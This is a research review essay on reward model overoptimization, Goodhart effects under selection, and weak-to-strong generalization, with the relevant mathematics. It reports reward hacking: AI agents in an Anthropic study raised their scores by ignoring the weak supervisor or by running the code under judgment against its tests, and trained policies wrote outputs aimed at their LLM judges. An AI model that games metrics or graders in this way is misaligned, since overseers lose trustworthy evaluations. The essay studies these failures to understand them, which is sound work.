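$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in true score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much optimization initially raises the true score, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Both coefficients are fitted and depend on the grader. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.

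The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that $d$, or four times the peak's KL distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small distances.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. We would expect this if both are one problem, since a new kind of failure could have shown up as a break in the curve.

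As the proxy grew, $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ stayed almost constant. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also report what they call weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

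Reinforcement learning took a much larger KL distance than best-of-n both to improve the true score and to damage it. KL distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning.

The two methods looked far more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same true gain, but it later reached a higher peak. The resemblance is good evidence for the single-problem view because it suggests that a rise in the proxy score has similar consequences whichever method produces it. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given KL distance. It acted like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn this may depend on their training settings.

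Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for both. Runs against a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. If a more capable policy found more of the grader's errors, the gap should have widened. But Gao and colleagues note that two policy sizes can't establish a trend.

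Gao et al. explain their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories of Goodhart's law. They interpret the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and true scores as regressional Goodhart. They expect extremal Goodhart to explain most of the later fall in the true score, because optimization moves the outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments.

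Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warn that their curves may not hold for models that are powerful enough. The experiment did not test which kinds of Goodhart effect were at work. It therefore shows that overoptimization can occur in policies that were probably too weak to plan it, but not what happens with stronger policies.

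One of their examples also shows that the gold model makes mistakes. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves therefore measure how far one reward model departs from another, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curves miss any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

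### Overoptimization on a fixed file

If overoptimization happened only when a grader scored a policy's new outputs, DPO should be immune to it. DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the score:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL penalty again. For two responses to the same prompt, the last term is the same and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The usual model of preferences makes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ equal to $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO puts the policy itself in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes

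$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

averaged over a fixed file of preferred responses $y_w$ and rejected responses $y_l$. The policy writes nothing during training and no grader scores it. In form, DPO is ordinary supervised classification.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO still overoptimizes. They used about 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logarithmic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. For each method, they tried seven values of $\beta$ and trained for one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset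 on 256 held-out prompts, and they used its judgments as the true score.

The win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew, under all three losses. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after 25% of the data, then got worse as the KL distance kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

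Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. Gao's best-of-n curve, which is a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL distance, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore show that win rates rise and then fall, as Gao's curves do, but they don't show whether DPO is more like reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

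DPO is known to exaggerate any preference for length in its data, but this alone doesn't explain the fall, which persisted even when Rafailov and colleagues added a penalty for length. They also could not have predicted the fall from the training statistics, because among models of the same size, those that classified the preference pairs more accurately did not write better summaries.

This counts against a sharp divide between fixed data and policy search. But it supports the single-problem view less than it first appears to, because the cause may have little to do with the supervisor's errors. Rafailov and colleagues think the causes in DPO and RLHF may differ. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats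 A. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest when they are equally likely after training. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to C, which nobody judged, and splits the rest equally between A and B.

Rafailov and colleagues confirmed the problem in a small artificial task with three demonstrations and one preference as training data. All three losses moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the preference data. This can happen even when the preference is correct. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar problem in a practical task, where models had to produce audio settings in a strict format. With a weak KL penalty, DPO failed to keep the format on unfamiliar test inputs. An online method avoided this failure because the model generated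 its own training outputs and the grader gave every badly formatted one a score of −1.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same IPO loss for both. The offline version learned from a fixed set of response comparisons, while the online version sampled responses from the current policy and ranked them with a proxy preference model trained on those same comparisons. A separate gold model supplied the true score on four datasets.

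In both online training and training on fixed data, the true score rose and then fell as KL distance increased, as the single-problem view predicts. But online training generally did better at the same KL distance and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tuned its settings less. Poor coverage or quality in the fixed data could not convincingly explain the gap. More influence over the data therefore did not mean more damage, and the procedures in the table are not ordered by harm.

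*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that offline methods regularize badly because they measure the policy only on old data. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) attribute overoptimization to excessive distance from the reference policy, and report less of it when they update the reference policy during training. Both remedies change how training controls the policy's movement and leave the labels unchanged.

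### When hard selection wastes effort and when it does harm

Selection sometimes helps without limit and sometimes backfires, and the single-problem view also has to account for this. Much of the difference comes from the tail of the grader's error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* explains why for errors that are independent of the goal.

Let true quality $g$ lie between 0 and 1, let a candidate's score be $g$ plus an error, and keep only candidates that score above a high threshold $m$. A candidate then needs an error of at least $m - g$. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, those that exceed a given level exceed it by the same average amount, whatever the level. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further therefore leaves the average quality of the survivors unchanged.

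Under a power law, where the density of errors falls as $x^{-b}$, the expected overshoot is $(m-g)/(b-2)$, so it grows with the error the candidate needed to pass. For example, if $b = 4$ and the threshold is 10, a worthless candidate needs an error of 10 and has an expected score of 15 if it passes. A perfect candidate needs an error of 9 and has an expected score of 14.5 if it passes. Score and quality therefore become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

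Raising the threshold also makes quality matter less. At a threshold of 10, the worthless candidate is about 73% as likely to pass as the perfect one, and at 1,000 it is 99.7% as likely. Average quality therefore rises at first, then falls back to its level with no selection. Hard selection does harm here by losing the gains that gentler selection had made.

Even mild selection can do harm. By the paper's rule of thumb for power-law errors, a proxy that correlates 0.99 with the goal may mislead anyone who keeps less than the top 14%, and keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends on the goal being bounded. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in 4 million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the candidates that score highest on the proxy are also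 the best by the goal.

The same condition matters in RLHF. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while being no more useful than the starting policy and at almost no KL distance from it.

The reason is how much KL divergence it takes to make rare outputs more common. Raising the probability of some kind of output from $q$ to a small fraction $s$ takes roughly $s\log(s/q)$ nats. Suppose outputs with an error above $t$ originally have probability $t^{-3}$, and a policy produces them a fraction $10/t$ of the time. This adds about 10 points to the average score whatever the value of $t$, but it takes about 0.15 nats at $t$ = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at $t$ = 1,000,000. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$, it would take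 about 10 nats in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality instead grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound.

They also show that a similar divide appears if a person discards everything below a score threshold. This favours the single-problem view, since the outcome then depends on the errors and the degree of selection, not on the learning algorithm. It also means that KL distance measures the degree of selection poorly when errors are heavy-tailed.

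Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did a Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would move a policy about 13 nats from where it started, yet the policy would gain less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

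If most reward models are like these two, heavy tails probably don't explain why the true score fell in Gao's experiments. The other possible explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is true of real reward models.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They distinguish four outcomes of ever harder selection:

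- **No Goodhart:** the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the goal stays stuck below its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal falls to its minimum.

For a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with covariance $c$, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal above a high threshold $m$ approaches

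$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + 2c}\; m$$

With the earlier variances of 4 and 1, the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.71 when $c = 1$ and rises to 1 when $c = -1$, and both outcomes are benign. Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so harder selection makes the outcome steadily worse. Such a grader would overrate bad answers by more than it recognizes good ones.

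The expected goal is still a linear function of the proxy, as with independent normal errors, so it doesn't rise and then fall in either case. This fits Gao and colleagues' guess that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors fall on the worst candidates. The average goal then shrinks in proportion to $m^{-(b-1)}$, so raising the threshold tenfold divides it by 100 when $b = 3$ and by 1,000 when $b = 4$, where the tail is thinner. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that thicker tails are not always worse.

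### How far a finite search can go wrong

These results mostly concern unlimited selection, but a developer using best-of-n looks at a finite number of outputs. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) bound the damage for a finite search. They assume that the grader's errors average zero, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, and are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance $v$.

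For any positive number $\lambda$, the expected largest of $n$ such errors is at most $(\log n)/\lambda + \lambda v/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{largest error}\big] \le \sqrt{2v\log n}$$

Apart from the offset, the winning output's score can't exceed its true quality by more than this on average. The bound is zero for $n = 1$, because there is no selection. With $v = 1$, it is about 2.4 for $n = 16$, 3.7 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 5.3 for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. Choosing the output the grader scores highest, instead of the truly best of the same $n$ outputs, loses at most twice this bound in true quality on average.

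This slow, smooth growth fits the single-problem view. But it describes an upper limit, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim that actual losses follow it. True quality also need not fall as the limit grows, because the best available output improves with $n$ too.

A developer can lower the limit by averaging several judges, but only to the extent that their errors differ. If ten judges have errors with variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.5, averaging them reduces the variance to 0.55, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. Comparing the judges' answers can't reveal the error they all share.

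### Why a difference of degree may still matter

Someone who holds that the setups fail differently can accept most of this argument and still keep the practical distinction, because two procedures on the same scale may be very far apart. The formula for best-of-n implies that no output can become more than $n$ times as common as before. If one output in a million exploits a blind spot, best-of-16 can produce it at most 16 times in a million. Fine-tuning on the winners and repeating the process can multiply its frequency by up to 16 each round, or by up to about a million over five rounds. Copying fixed labels involves no such repeated multiplication.

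The bounds for a finite search also depend on where the outputs come from. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the grader's errors still average zero and stay light-tailed at every step, given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning tends to break this condition because it shifts the outputs toward those that the grader overrates. The case for two kinds of failure is based on this shift, which can also be described as a violated assumption in a theorem about selection.

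A smooth curve at low or moderate strength doesn't rule out a jump later either. Gao and colleagues suggest that adversarial Goodhart may come with "phase changes that break the trends" they measured. Their best-of-n prediction held from 6 to 10 nats for one small policy. A developer who trains a much more capable policy for much longer would be relying on the curve outside the range anyone had checked.

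## What happens when strong models are trained on fixed weak labels

If a weak supervisor's errors act as noise, a strong student should average them out and perform close to its ceiling. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this. Nearly all their students beat their supervisors, but most stayed well below the ceiling, and they had learned some of the supervisors' mistakes.

### Three tasks

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

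In the chess task, a model read the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to predict the best next move. The supervisor labelled each of 50,000 puzzles with the move to which it assigned the highest probability. The third task, reward modelling, used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Here each weak label was the supervisor's probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other.

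| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap in size is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The weakest result is on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues list the difference between this result and the language results as an open question.

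PGR can also fail to show that training on weak labels made the strong model worse, because it leaves out how well the model did before fine-tuning. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did without fine-tuning.

### Drawing on what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues improved the language results with a *confidence loss*, which replaces the weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's own answer:

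$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{y} + \alpha\,\hat{y}$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the supervisor's probability, $\hat{y}$ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's answer. During the first fifth of training, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others, so the student starts by learning from the weak labels alone.

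Suppose the supervisor assigns a correct answer only a 30% probability of being right, but the student judges it correct. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the supervisor's mistake no longer trains the student to reject the answer. But the same weighting applies when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, and then it strengthens the student's mistake just as much.

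With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. The rounding step uses a threshold that counts exactly half of each batch as "yes", so the developer has to know roughly how common each answer is.

On chess, training two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student improved results. The supervisor labelled puzzles for the smaller one, which labelled new puzzles for the larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the student. The largest students gained the most. In preliminary tests, the method did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

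For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This *generative fine-tuning* raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. PGR reached about 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the true answers, which a developer without those answers couldn't identify.

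### How much the students copy

When students were much larger than their supervisor, their accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell well before they had seen all the data once. Longer training on the weak labels should do little damage if the supervisor's errors are only noise. The students also could not have been memorizing repeated examples, so Burns and colleagues concluded that they were learning the supervisor's errors.

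Stopping training at the best moment would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest gained only about 5 of those 15 points, because it is impossible to tell from the weak labels when the student starts learning their mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. On all three tasks, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

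More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels and the training objective rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. The confidence loss reduced copying further, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

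This is evidence against the prediction that stronger students will always find and repeat more of their supervisor's mistakes. Larger students still copy some mistakes, and how much copying declines with size may depend on the kind of errors the supervisor makes.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and gets a random 30% of them wrong. When the true answer is "yes", 70% of the labels are "yes", so a student that minimizes cross-entropy loss learns to give "yes" a probability of 70%. When the true answer is "no", it learns to give "yes" a probability of 30%. The more probable answer is correct in both cases, so with enough data, a student can answer every question correctly after training on labels that are only 70% accurate.

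A finite set of labels gives some of this benefit. If a student treats eleven similar questions alike and each has an independent 70% chance of a correct label, the majority label is correct about 92% of the time. But if the supervisor gets all eleven wrong for the same reason, the majority label is wrong too.

Real supervisors can make both systematic and random errors. For example, a supervisor might always misjudge a recognizable 10% of questions and also flip 20% of all its labels at random. Its labels would then be right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A student that learns the systematic errors can still average out the random ones, which would raise its accuracy to at most 90%.

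Burns and colleagues found much the same in a small experiment on science questions. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The supervisor probes could use only some of the activations, while the student probe could use all of them and could therefore reproduce any supervisor's answers. The student barely outperformed its supervisors. But when the researchers trained it on true answers with enough random flips to match the supervisors' error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because it removed the flips but kept the supervisor's own errors.

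They also fine-tuned students on sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. In some sets the errors were random, and in others they were on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the questions where the ceiling model was least confident. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned to imitate errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned to imitate a real weak model's errors. With random errors, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

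The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a teacher. With enough examples, a student might do better with a supervisor that errs randomly on 20% of questions than with one that errs predictably on 10%. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model where only part of each supervisor's error passes to the student. In that model, the best supervisor depends partly on the student, and choosing the supervisor with the lowest error can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice.

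These results are another reason not to call imitation errors "regressional". The usual regressional model assumes independent noise, but much of the error these students copied was systematic. "Label noise" describes the random errors, which do the least lasting damage. Systematic errors remain after averaging, and *bias* is a more accurate word for them.

Whether a weak model's errors are random or systematic depends on the student. A weak model with fixed weights always gives the same probability for the same question, so its errors are random only relative to a student that can't find the pattern in its training examples. More examples can help the student average out errors it can't predict, but they can also help it learn to predict them. This is why, in theory, a student with unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly.

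### Why a student might do better than its labels

Researchers have recently proposed several theories of why the student doesn't copy its supervisor completely. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which the student improves on its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. It adds that such results typically don't guarantee this improvement under practical training methods.

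*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a student that could learn its supervisor's mistakes, but whose training stops before it learns too many. The student first learns the parts of the supervisor's answers that are about as simple as the true function, while the more complicated parts of its own function hardly change from their starting values. This fits the rise and fall in student accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training, though the theory concerns much simpler networks.

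*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student that chooses from the same set of functions as its teacher and trains to convergence, so neither a larger set of functions nor early stopping can explain any improvement over the teacher. The paper treats the number of examples the teacher labels as a factor in the result. When the student has more features than the teacher, the student's size also matters.

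In all three accounts, the improvement comes from the match between the student, the supervisor and the training procedure. None of them implies that a supervisor's errors are harmless in general, and a student that is unusually good at predicting its supervisor could lose the benefit.

### When imitation is easy

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of that possibility by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated whether the weak model thought the answer was correct, so the student could reproduce the weak labels by reading them. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still did well on several tasks.

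This matters because, as Burns and colleagues warn, future models may predict human mistakes much better than these students could predict a small model's mistakes. A commenter on their Alignment Forum post gives the example of a student learning that its supervisor prefers answers that flatter. The comment assumes that the student predicts the true answer and the supervisor's label separately, which would give it a theory of the supervisor's mistakes.

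*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests human labels on a gender-prediction task where pretrained models do much better than people. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set and about 54% on the training set. Prompting a model with these labels failed to draw out its full ability. Systematic error should have this effect, because consistent mistakes don't average out. However, the test used prompting instead of fine-tuning and covered only one task.

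Burns and colleagues also worried that pretraining had already shown the students how to do the test tasks, and they used images to check. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for students built on DINO, a family of vision models that had never seen a category label. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against 74.9%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. So a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that the student never saw as labelled answers, at least in image recognition. This result makes the worry about pretraining less serious than the one about easy imitation, which the experiments support.

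### Relying on the student has its own failures

Newer methods are designed to use the weak labels less. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a student model, Qwen-14B, to estimate the chance that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The student needed true answers from a different dataset, ARC, to learn to make these estimates.

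They tested the method on three of the datasets Burns and colleagues used: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense reading questions). The supervisors were GPT-2 and the larger Qwen-1.8B. The table gives PGR in percent.

| Supervisor and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46 | 61 | 65 |
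| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4 | −11 | 15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45 | 59 | 71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18 | 33 | 41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21 | 21 | 45 |

The selective method did best in every case. The confidence loss, which encourages a student to trust its own predictions, can do worse than plain fine-tuning on the weak labels. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it left the student with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% from plain fine-tuning and 64.9% for the supervisor itself.

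Part of the selective method's gain comes from training on the extra ARC task. Lang and colleagues also trained a student on that task without using its estimates to select labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this alone produced about three quarters of the method's improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA.

The student's estimates of what it knew also transferred poorly to harder work. Lang and colleagues measured how well the estimates separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With training on ARC, the estimates scored 89 on SciQ but only 64 on Winogrande, a harder common-sense test, and 48 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, which is no better than chance. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant for questions beyond the supervisor's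 ability.

A student's own knowledge can also lead it to the wrong concept. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge poems without any labels that revealed the rule. The model did no better than guessing. Weak labels would at least have contained some information about which judgment the developer wanted.

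*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) studied methods that use either no labels or labels for easy examples only. All the prompting and probing methods it tested performed worse when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth, and combining several predictors only partly helped. The paper points out that without true labels, such failures could go unnoticed. The confidence loss relies on a similar assumption, that what comes most naturally to the student is what the developer wants.

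### Learning from a weak agent's failures

Most of these experiments use yes-or-no questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used tasks with many steps: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (AlfWorld). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert demonstrations and had it attempt each task several times. They then merged its attempts into a tree, in which two attempts share a path until their actions differ.

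The strong model, Llama-2-13B, learned from this tree in one of two ways. With DPO, it learned to prefer the better of two continuations from the same point. In the other method, a search procedure picked the most successful path through the tree, and the model imitated it. The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
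| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, DPO on the weak model's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong model, best paths in the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The strong model did better with the weak model's attempts than with expert demonstrations alone. The simulated environment, not the weak model, scored each attempt by how well it completed the task, so the strong model received true scores for a weak model's behaviour. The result shows that a weak agent's failures contain useful information once something reliable has identified them as failures, but not what would happen if the weak agent had to identify them itself.

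Adding more attempts also helped only up to a point. Ye and colleagues found that the average reward on AlfWorld fell when they used more than seven attempts per tree, and they saw a decline on WebShop too.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that copying a weak model's answers directly holds the student to a less capable policy and damages general abilities it already has. It proposes adding the difference between a better and a worse small model to the student's own starting point, so that the student would learn the direction of improvement without being pulled down to the small model's level.

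### A PGR of 97%, and what it took

The highest recent score comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base. The models were tested on three yes-or-no tasks: choosing the better chat reply, checking mathematics and checking code. Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% on the chat task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 97%.

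The agents' best method also worked on the other two tasks, with a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. Their second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this early trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

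The agents that reached 97% could submit each idea to a server that returned its PGR, and calculating PGR requires true answers. They therefore selected methods using a measure that a developer would lack when supervising a model beyond human ability, so the result doesn't show that weak labels can now draw out 97% of any strong model's knowledge. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true answers many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of this process.

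Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and got the right answers from the tests. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The exploitation came from agents searching for a high PGR, not from the students trained on fixed labels.

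### Outputs that nobody wrote for the supervisor

Even in their reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the reward models. They write that they "do not study the RL step" and treat the accuracy of the reward model as the goal.

The replies in the comparison data came from a collection OpenAI had already made. So if a student copies its supervisor's preference for flattery, its test accuracy shows the resulting harm only at the level of flattery already in those replies. In the chess task, the student produces its own moves, but the supervisor never scores them. None of the students in these fixed-label experiments produced an output because its weak supervisor would accept it.

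## When a policy is optimized against a grader, is the failure adversarial?

Gao and colleagues doubted that their small policies could carry out adversarial strategies, and attributed most of the damage to extremal effects. Three experiments from 2026 trained more capable models against LLM judges, and some of the resulting outputs seem written more for the judge than for the user. For example, they contain passages in the judge's voice or praise for the output itself. Whether this makes the failure adversarial depends on how the term is defined.

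### What would tell the readings apart

On the extremal reading, the policy drifts during training into outputs that the grader misjudges. For this to happen, the policy needs no information about the grader beyond its scores.

In its loose sense, "adversarial" covers any search that finds the grader's errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the word this way when it calls a training method an "adversarial-example generator". Any drift into the grader's errors is adversarial in this sense, so the loose label doesn't distinguish between the readings.

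Manheim and Garrabrant's strict definition of adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with a goal of its own. We can't directly observe a language model's goals, but an agent that wanted a high score and shaped its outputs to get one would have to rely on information about what this particular grader will accept. We can therefore test for strict adversarial Goodhart by checking whether the policy's behaviour depends on such information.

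Suppose that grader A overrates long answers and grader B overrates a confident tone. Researchers give the policy a question together with a description of one grader, $d_A$ or $d_B$, and then have both graders score the output. Let $S_A(d_B)$ be grader A's average score for outputs that the policy wrote after reading about grader B, and define the other three averages in the same way. The policy fits its outputs to the grader it has read about if

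$$\big[S_A(d_A) - S_A(d_B)\big] + \big[S_B(d_B) - S_B(d_A)\big] > 0$$

For example, grader A might give 0.90 to outputs meant for it and 0.70 to outputs meant for B, while B gives 0.85 to outputs meant for it and 0.75 to those meant for A. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30. A policy that has drifted into a single persuasive style writes the same thing after either grader's description, so both differences are zero. If one description prompts better work, it raises one difference and lowers the other by about the same amount, so the sum barely changes.

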